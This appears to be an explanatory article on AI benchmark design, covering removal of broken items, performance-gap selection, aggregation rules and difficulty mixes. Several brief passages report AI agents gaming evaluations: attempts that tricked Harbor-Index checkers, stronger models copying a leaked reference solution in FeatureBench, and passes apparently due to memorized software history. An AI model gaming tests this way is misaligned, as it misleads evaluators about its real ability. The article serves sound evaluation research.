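Real defects don't always make a task impossible, since a model sometimes guesses what a faulty checker will accept. If half of the broken items are each passed by at least one model, the filter keeps 15 of them along with the 97 sound ones. Broken items then make up 13% of the set, still more than four times the original 3%.

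### From 6,627 items to 82

Shi and colleagues expected this problem when they built Harbor-Index, a set of hard items for agents, and they spent most of their effort removing defects.

| Stage | Items left |
|---|---|
| All items from 54 benchmarks | 6,627 |
| Three leading models succeed in at most 6 of 18 attempts | 1,311 |
| AI audit | 307 |
| Human review | more than 110 |
| Choice by a senior panel | 100 |
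| Repair, or removal if repair failed | 82 |

The 18 attempts came from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each run three times under each of two scaffolds. For the AI audit, Gemini 3 Flash read each item's instructions, tests, reference solution and attempt records. It judged whether the tests checked only what the instructions required, and whether the difficulty came from real reasoning or skill rather than from details such as an unstated number of decimal places.

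The AI audit probably discarded some good items. Shi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 repeat it on 74 items. Opus and Gemini, the cheaper model, made the same decision on 69 of them, and Opus accepted the other five, which Gemini had rejected. Opus accepted 21 items in all, so if its decisions were right, Gemini rejected about a quarter of the good ones. A designer who starts with 1,311 candidates and needs 100 can tolerate that loss.

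Fourteen human reviewers then checked the 307 remaining tasks and rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken. The share of broken tasks among the original 1,311 was probably higher, because the AI audit had already removed many of them.

GAIA2 tests agents in a changing simulated world. All four of its items that reached the reviewers were impossible, because the checker waited for simulation events that never fired and every attempt ran out of time. The fault was in the code that converted GAIA2 to Harbor's format, and anyone who assembles a suite from other people's datasets could introduce a similar one. The checker for one SWE-bench Pro item rejected correct solutions because it required particular strings and log messages that the instructions never mentioned.

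The senior panel's 100 items went through repeated rounds of repair and retesting, and 18 were dropped because they were still broken or had become too easy. GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex scaffold had the best score on the final 82, at 28.0%. The announcement on the project's website, Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index*, gives 25.6%, a difference of two items.

The announcement also describes a later check, in which an AI judge reviewed 1,414 attempts at the final items. It found 9 attempts that had tricked the checker and 39 that had failed because of faults in the checker or the computing setup, so about 97% of the results were right. But on a very hard test, even a small rate of wrong failures can hide a sizeable share of the successes. Only 143 of the attempts had passed. If all 39 wrongly failed attempts deserved to pass and the 9 tricks didn't, the overall pass rate would rise from 10.1%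 to 12.2%.

### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is especially vulnerable to broken questions because it admitted questions only if leading models failed them. An easy question submitted with a wrong answer would usually have passed this difficulty check. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which ran the project, report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) that about 13,000 questions passed the check and went to expert reviewers, who were not expected to verify each solution in full.

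The organisers later recruited students from leading US universities to solve samples of 200 questions. After two rounds of checks and corrections, the organisers estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the published answers. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, separately compared the biology and chemistry answers with published literature and judged about 29% of them wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

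Part of the difference comes from how auditors count disagreement. In a review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the organisers put the rate at about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed. Some questions also draw on contributors' unpublished laboratory experience, so a reviewer who finds no support for an answer in the literature hasn't necessarily found an error.

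In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. One wrong answer concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. If the same model does both jobs, it should in theory accept every draft. The original answer was that it would accept fewer, an error that came from treating small rounding differences in hardware as a property of the method.

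These counts include revisions that changed only the written explanation, which doesn't affect scores, so they don't show that 73% of the questions were broken. The test results give a better estimate. On text-only items whose question or answer had changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, a gain of 38 points. On all text-only items, it rose from 33.4% to 43.3%, a gain of 10 points. If scores on the other items stayed the same, those with a changed question or answer make up about 10/38, or 26%, of the text-only items. The other models' results imply similar shares.

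All seven models in the published comparison did better on these corrected questions than on the whole test, so the questions had mostly looked hard because of their defects. But the corrections may favour models somewhat, because Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to flag suspicious questions and models' suggestions to help repair them. Human experts made the final decisions.

The corrections raised scores without reordering the models. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first and Grok 4.1 last, though Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9. The defects therefore distorted estimates of how much the models could still improve more than they distorted the ranking.

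The original organisers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, half are reasoning questions and half are knowledge questions, and the test makes up 10% of the company's overall index.

### Checkers that reject correct code

SWE-bench Verified shows that defects can survive human review. Its designers had three software engineers examine each of 1,699 candidate items and kept 500. By early 2026, the best scores were rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures.

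OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 82 (59.4%). The tests for 49 of these required details of one particular solution, and the tests for 26 checked for features that the task description didn't mention. The remaining 7 had other problems.

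One item asks for an improvement to a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. Its tests import a function called get_annotation, but the description doesn't give that name, so a correct solution that names the function differently fails. Another item describes one bug, but its tests come from a code change that fixed three.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 audited items, which o3 often failed. The audit didn't cover the other 362. The 82 flawed items make up 16.4% of the full 500, so if no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. Yet the best model in R&D World's table from June scored 95.5%, so it must have passed at least about 60 of them.

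GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and it probably solved some of them from memory. The tests for one item required a parameter called edit_only, which the description didn't spell out, so the item tested whether a model had memorized the software's history. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public items are broken. An AI-assisted review found 200 broken items, and human engineers found 249. The two reviews differed most over tests too weak to reject incomplete solutions. Human reviewers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the items, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review.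 Items with weak tests look easier than they are, so a difficulty filter would tend to remove them. The best model passed 80.3% of the items, so if 30% are broken, it must have passed broken items that make up at least a tenth of the total.

### Signals of a broken item

If a strong model fails an item that weaker models pass, the item is worth checking. Qian and colleagues' inversion score counts such cases. But this check misses items that every model fails, such as the four from GAIA2, and it also flags some sound items. If a strong model passes each sound item 90% of the time and a weak one 60%, the strong model will fail and the weak one pass on 6% of them, or 60 in 1,000. Running both models three times and flagging only items that the strong model always fails and the weak one always passes reduces the expected number of false alarms to about 0.2 per 1,000.

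When several strong models give the same "wrong" answer, it is evidence that the answer key is faulty. Zhai and colleagues collected eight attempts per question from each of several models and looked for extreme disagreement with the key. The strength of the evidence depends on the answer format. If three models each pick one of four wrong options at random, they will all choose the same one 1 time in 16. But they are very unlikely to produce the same long formula by chance.

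Zhai and colleagues' corrections also reduced GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the mismatch between stated confidence and accuracy, from 63 to 28 on the corrected questions. Many of the model's confident answers that had been marked wrong were right.

Models trained on similar data can share a misconception, and designers of hard tests want questions that expose one. So when models agree on an answer that differs from the key, an expert has to decide whether the key is wrong. Checking for agreement also misses ambiguous questions on which models give different answers, and wrong keys that models have memorised. It is of little use for programming items, where correct solutions can look quite different.

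The easiest check is to run the reference solution through the checker, which requires no models. If the solution fails repeatedly, the fault is in the solution, the checker or the computing setup. This test would catch many impossible items, but the SWE-bench items above would pass it because their tests were written alongside the reference solutions. It also misses errors that the reference and the checker share. In one rejected Harbor candidate, a faulty distance formula had produced the expected output, so the checker rejected correct answers from agents that used the right formula. A second solution, written by someone who hasn't seen the first, would expose both kinds of defect, but it would take much more expert time.

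### What a performance gap catches and lets in

Filtering by performance gap removes every item that all models fail, since the gap is zero. In the example with 1,000 items, it removes all 30 broken ones without an audit, while a difficulty filter keeps them. If the designer also requires stronger models to do better than weaker ones, the filter removes many items whose answer key is wrong but happens to match the weak models' answers.

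It also removes the 97 sound items that no model can solve yet, which leave room for future models. A designer who wants to keep those items and still remove most of the broken ones can accept items with a clear gap between models and audit only the 127 that every model failed. Suppose the audit catches 90% of the broken items and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones. That leaves 3 broken items and about 87 sound ones, so the broken share falls from 24% to 3.3%, close to what it was before the filter.

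Items with a clear gap still need spot checks, because some defects create gaps. The item that required edit_only would separate a model that remembered the parameter from one that didn't, even if both could write the code equally well. In FeatureBench, another source of Harbor items, the designers had left a copy of the reference solution where agents could find it. According to Terminal-Bench, stronger models copied it to pass. A gap filter would tend to select such an item because strong models pass it and weak ones fail, and the check for inversions would not flag it.

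Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* warns that new agents will keep finding shortcuts and readings of the instructions that no earlier agent tried. It therefore recommends giving each item a version number. After a repair, the benchmark's operators can rerun or regrade only the items that changed and keep the other results.

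## Selection compared with simple aggregation

Selecting tasks requires reference models, a selection rule, and an audit of the chosen tasks. A designer can avoid all three by running every available task and averaging the scores.

The main advantage of averaging all the tasks is that nobody has to defend a choice of tasks. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) shows how much that choice can matter. It ranks 55 models by their average score on every possible set of four tasks from SuperGLUE's eight. The 70 sets produce six different top-ranked models and nearly 60 different top threes.

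A broad average also covers abilities that a small set may miss. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) collected 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. They ranked the models using either the full collection or only ten benchmarks from an older Artificial Analysis index, and compared each ranking with results on benchmarks they had left out. When they fitted a response curve to each benchmark, the average rank correlation was 0.839 with the full collection and 0.804 with the ten. When they averaged standardised scores instead, it was 0.827 and 0.819, and that difference could be chance. The extra benchmarks therefore helped mainly when the method allowed for differences in difficulty. The ten were not chosen by performance gap, so this isn't a direct test of gap selection.

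An average over a fixed list of tasks also keeps its meaning as models improve, whereas a selected set becomes outdated. But if a designer adds every new dataset, the list changes, and this year's average won't be comparable with last year's. Using every available dataset is also a form of selection, because people chose which datasets to build. Dehghani and colleagues point out that nearly all of GLUE's tasks require a model to judge how two pieces of text relate, which favours models that can process both together.

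### Equal weights and unequal influence

Even in an equally weighted average, tasks on which models' scores differ more have more influence on the ranking. In the invented table, M1 beats M5 by 40 points on B, which adds 6.7 points to its lead in the six-task average, while its 2-point lead on A adds only 0.3. Dropping the tasks on which models nearly tie therefore usually changes the ranking very little.

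The exception is when two models have similar scores. Without A and E, M1 and M2 have the same average, so M1's lead in the full table came entirely from 1-point differences on A and E, which could easily be luck. Including A and E also dilutes the differences on the other tasks. M1 leads M5 by 24.5 points without them and 16.8 with them.

Other ways of combining the same scores also change the result:

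| Rule | M1 | M2 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.0 | 61.7 | M1 |
| Average without A and E | 68.0 | 68.0 | Tie |
| Average with B and C merged | 58.6 | 60.1 | M2 |
| Geometric mean | 42.5 | 39.9 | M1 |
| Average rank (lower is better) | 1.3 | 2.1 | M1 |

The geometric mean multiplies the six scores and takes the sixth root. Dehghani and colleagues suggest it as a way to stop tasks with more headroom from dominating an average. Here, though, M1's 3% on E is one and a half times M2's 2%. That one-point lead has more influence than M1's 10-point lead on B, and M2 would win if E were left out.

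Duplicates are a more serious problem for simple aggregation, because they can change the ranking even when models' scores are not close. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, Sha and Zhao found that removing MMLU-Pro changed the effective number of dimensions by less than 0.02, so the other five benchmarks already covered what it measured. IFEval, which tests instruction following, had the weakest correlations with the other benchmarks, yet it and MMLU-Pro each count for a sixth of the average.

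Some scoring rules concentrate the weight even further. SWE-fficiency tests whether agents can make software run faster. According to *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026), a few items with small speed-ups can account for most of the weight in its leaderboard score. The paper recommends publishing each item's weight so that readers can tell a broad improvement from a few avoided failures.

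### A score as an average over difficulty

Sun and colleagues work out exactly how a benchmark's mix of difficulties affects its scores. They place each item on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). If s(z) is a model's expected score on items of difficulty z, its score on a benchmark with n items is

score = [ s(z₁) + s(z₂) + … + s(zₙ) ] / n

An evaluator who cares about a different mix of difficulties wants the average of s(z) over that mix. Sun and colleagues measure how far apart the two mixes are with the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the items would have to move along the scale, on average, to turn one mix into the other. If the gap between two models changes by at most L points per unit of difficulty, then

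| gap on the benchmark − gap on the intended mix | ≤ L × distance

Suppose one model's lead over another grows steadily from 0 points on the easiest items to 30 on the hardest, so L is 30. If the intended mix is spread evenly over the difficulty scale, the true lead is 15 points. A benchmark of mostly easy items, with an average difficulty of 0.3 and a distance of 0.2 from the intended mix, would show a lead of 9 points. This is 6 points too low, which equals the limit of 30 × 0.2.

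The benchmark still ranks the models correctly here because the true lead is larger than 6 points. But if the lead ran from −12 points on the easiest items to 18 on the hardest, the true lead would be 3 points and the benchmark would show −3, ranking the wrong model first.

A benchmark can also miss progress. If it has no items with difficulties between 0.5 and 0.6, and a model improves only in that interval, the model's score won't change. Sun and colleagues prove that when an improvement is no wider than the largest empty interval, no test can be guaranteed to detect it better than chance, however many times the evaluator repeats the runs. If the improvement is wider, enough repeated runs will reveal it. The first result describes a worst case, since real progress is rarely confined to a gap.

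### Twenty-five benchmarks

Sun and colleagues used item response theory to estimate item difficulties for 25 benchmarks. They ran 12 models of very different sizes on most of the benchmarks and used published results for the agent benchmarks. They then compared the spread of difficulties in each benchmark with an even spread.

Ten of the 25 benchmarks had a distance of at least 0.10 from an even spread. The furthest was ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, at 0.178. Eight had an empty interval at least 0.10 wide, and the widest was 0.217 on AMC23, a set of 40 competition mathematics problems. HumanEval was the only benchmark in both groups, so a benchmark with an even overall mix can still have gaps. CORE-Bench Hard had the smallest distance, at 0.036, but an empty interval of 0.113.

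A large distance is a fault only if the evaluator wanted an even spread. Sun and colleagues prove that an even spread is the safest target for an evaluator who doesn't know where on the scale two models differ, and they don't recommend it when the evaluator knows more. The distance also depends on their scale, which always puts the easiest item at 0 and the hardest at 1. One exceptionally hard item can therefore push all the others towards 0 and make the benchmark look far from even.

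### What difficulty filters do to the mix

The same measure shows how much a filter distorts a benchmark. Suppose item difficulties run evenly from b = −3 to b = 3, every item has a discrimination of 1, and all the reference models have an ability of 0. Pass rates of 70% and 30% then correspond to b = −0.85 and b = 0.85, so a filter for pass rates between 30% and 70% keeps only items between 0.36 and 0.64 on the 0-to-1 scale. The filtered benchmark is a distance of 0.18 from an even spread, about the same as ScienceQA.

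The same filter keeps a wider range of difficulties if the reference models vary more in ability. If half have an ability of 2 and half an ability of −2, it keeps items from about b = −1.7 to b = 1.7, a range twice as wide. The same band of pass rates can therefore cover different ranges of difficulty, so a designer has to estimate the difficulties to know which ones the filter removed.

A filter that keeps only the hardest fifth of the scale has a distance of 0.4 and leaves the scale empty below 0.8. In the example where the true lead is 15 points, these items would show a lead of 27. The mid-range items would show the correct 15, but only because the lead grows steadily with difficulty. If the models differed only on items above 0.7, the mid-range items would show no lead at all.

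Selection can also bring a benchmark closer to its target. Sun and colleagues pruned eight mathematics benchmarks by marking evenly spaced points on the difficulty scale and keeping the unused item nearest to each point. They compared each benchmark's ranking of 12 models with the average ranking from the other seven benchmarks. The mean rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, while random pruning to the same sizes gave 0.895. About 60% of the gain came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, whose correlation rose from 0.601 to 0.790, and three of the eight didn't improve.

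### Tasks as voters

Designers who want varied tasks face another problem. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, describe it by comparing a suite to an election in which the tasks are the voters and the models are the candidates. Zhang and Hardt define diversity as how much the tasks' rankings disagree, from 0 if all tasks agree to 1 if the rankings are unrelated.

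One way to measure stability is to imagine replacing part of a task's answer key with random answers. This shrinks the gaps between models on that task but should keep their order, so it affects the average like lowering the task's weight. A program then searches for the combination of such changes that disturbs the overall ranking most.

| Suite | Diversity | Model pairs reversed | Largest move (share of the ranking) |
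|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard, first version | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |

Across seven suites and three artificial baselines, diversity correlated at 0.96 with the share of pairs reversed and at 0.77 with the largest move. These reversals and moves are worst cases, since the program can randomise 99% of a task's answers, which almost removes the task. The trade-off is also partly arithmetic, because if every task ranks the models in the same order, no set of weights can change the overall order.

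Removing redundant tasks leaves tasks that rank the models more differently, so the overall ranking depends more on the task weights. If a designer keeps only B and D from the invented table, M1 leads M2 when B has more than 70% of the weight, and M2 leads otherwise. With only B and C, M1 leads whatever the weights. A designer who selects tasks for low redundancy should therefore report the score on each task, because the overall ranking mostly reflects the choice of weights.

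Using ranks instead of scores doesn't solve the problem. Zhang and Hardt apply a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. With at least three tasks and three models, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions for every possible set of rankings:

- No single task decides the result.
- A model that wins on every task ranks higher overall.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two.

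The last condition fails when a suite ranks models by win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins. In one of Zhang and Hardt's examples, three models compete on nine tasks, and the first two have ten wins each. After a fourth model is added, the second has 19 wins and the first has 16, even though the order of the original three is unchanged on every task. A designer who expects to keep adding models should therefore avoid win rates, whether or not the suite's tasks were selected.

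*Beyond Arrow* (2026) replies that real rankings may be orderly enough to avoid this problem. One sufficient condition is that the models can be arranged in a line so that every ranking puts one model first and, on each side of it, places models lower the farther away they are. A designer can then compare each pair of models by which one is higher in the majority of rankings, and get a consistent leaderboard. The nine-task example does not meet this condition, since the first model beats the second on six tasks, the second beats the third on seven, and the third beats the first on five.

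### What selection costs

Selecting tasks by how models score on them requires a score matrix, which can cost more than the selection saves. Shi and colleagues spent more than $300,000 on computing before they could choose their 82 items, not counting the reviewers' time.

Ndzomga gives median costs for testing one agent on six benchmarks: $276 for Online Mind2Web, $163 for the SWE-bench Verified subset, $140 for GAIA, $66 for CoreBench Hard, $56 for USACO and $22 for TAU-bench Airline. The total is $723, so ten full runs cost about $7,200. Testing a later agent only on mid-range items saves about $447, or 62%. The number of later agents needed to recover the initial cost is

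initial full runs / share of cost saved = 10 / 0.62 = 16

Recovering the cost of 15 initial runs takes 24 later agents. Recovering the cost of ten takes 18 if the designer also gives every tenth later agent a full run to check the selection. All these figures assume that every item costs the same and that agents have typical prices, but the most expensive GAIA run cost $2,829, about 20 times the median.

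Selection saves money immediately if the full runs already exist. Vasilescu, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy and Taxonomy-Guided Benchmark Reduction for Spreadsheet Tasks*, used logs from Microsoft's Excel Agent, for which a full run took about four hours and cost roughly $1,000. Teams that develop such agents already do full runs from time to time, for example to approve a release. The researchers chose the items that best predicted the full score. When several items were nearly equal, they took the one that added the most variety in the type of spreadsheet work. The added variety reduced accuracy little or not at all, and it often improved predictions for configurations not used in the selection.

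A random subset saves as much as a selected one of the same size and needs no earlier runs. The $7,200 therefore pays only for the mid-range rule's more accurate ranking and lower risk of an unlucky draw.

Designers can also select datasets by their features, such as size and statistical properties, without running any models. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, tested several ways of doing this, including one that keeps adding the dataset least similar to those already chosen. On 112 datasets for classifying time series, such as sensor readings, the best method needed five datasets to reach a rank correlation of 0.95 with the full ranking. On 30 datasets for recommender systems, selection was barely better than chance. The approach depends on models ranking similarly on datasets with similar features, which a designer can't check without running some models.

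### Keeping every task and changing the weights

A designer who already has all the scores doesn't need to discard any. The simplest way to stop near-duplicate tasks from counting twice is to merge them into one column, as in the robotics audit. Reweighting also reduces the double counting, but more gradually.

*DriveHierarchy* (2026), a test of how well models that handle images and text drive, gives fixed shares of 30%, 30% and 40% to three levels of tasks. Within each level, a task gets less weight if its scores correlate strongly with those of other tasks. The designers calculated these weights after the first round of testing, then froze them so that later scores would stay comparable. Like selecting tasks for low redundancy, weighting them this way can favour noisy tasks.

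Lin and Lin avoid this by comparing written descriptions of the benchmarks instead of scores. Each benchmark's weight is

weight = 1 / (sum of its similarities to all benchmarks, including itself)

A benchmark unlike any other has a weight of 1, and two identical benchmarks have a weight of ½ each. When Lin and Lin added copies of existing benchmarks, models moved an average of 0.63 places in the ranking with these weights, compared with 1.95 with equal weights. But these weights were no better than equal weights at predicting rankings on left-out benchmarks. They also depend on the assumption that similar descriptions mean similar results, which was often untrue of the two cybersecurity suites.

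Missing scores complicate any reweighting. If two benchmarks that measure the same ability split one unit of weight equally, and a developer reports only one of them, that ability counts for half as much as intended. Lin and Lin solve this by calculating each model's weights from only the benchmarks it has scores on.

Their method also puts all models on one ability scale, so a model tested on hard benchmarks can be compared with one tested on easy ones. But a single number hides differences like M1's lead on B and M2's lead on D. Averaging the tasks within each domain and reporting the domains separately keeps these differences visible. Dehghani and colleagues found such differences in VTAB, a suite of 19 image tasks in three categories, where the best of 32 models differed between categories.

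### Which course suits which purpose

A short suite of mid-range tasks, with occasional full runs, works well for ranking today's models if the operator expects to test many more models or already has the results needed to choose the tasks. Ndzomga advises publishing the ranking from such a suite but not its raw scores. An operator who expects only a few more models is better off running every task or a random sample. If the scores come from developers' reports and many are missing, an ability scale that gives duplicates less weight is a better choice, because there is no complete set of scores from which to select tasks.

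If the best models already pass every item, reweighting the items can't reveal a later model's improvement. The designer needs to add harder items, check them for defects, and report their scores separately so that scores near zero aren't hidden in an average. Sun and colleagues used a language model to rewrite existing items at chosen difficulties. Adding three items to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps in difficulty by 33% on average. Because the new items were aimed at gaps between existing ones, they make a benchmark more sensitive within its current range but don't extend it to stronger models.

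To estimate performance in a domain, a designer should keep the full range of items and weight them to match the domain. Suppose a benchmark has 100 easy, 300 medium and 100 hard items, and a model passes 90%, 50% and 10% of them. Its unweighted score is 50%. If 60% of the real work is easy, 30% medium and 10% hard, its weighted score is 0.6 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.1 × 10, or 70%, with a standard error of about 2 points. A designer who had kept only the medium items would score the model at 50%, and no choice of weights could correct the 20-point underestimate.
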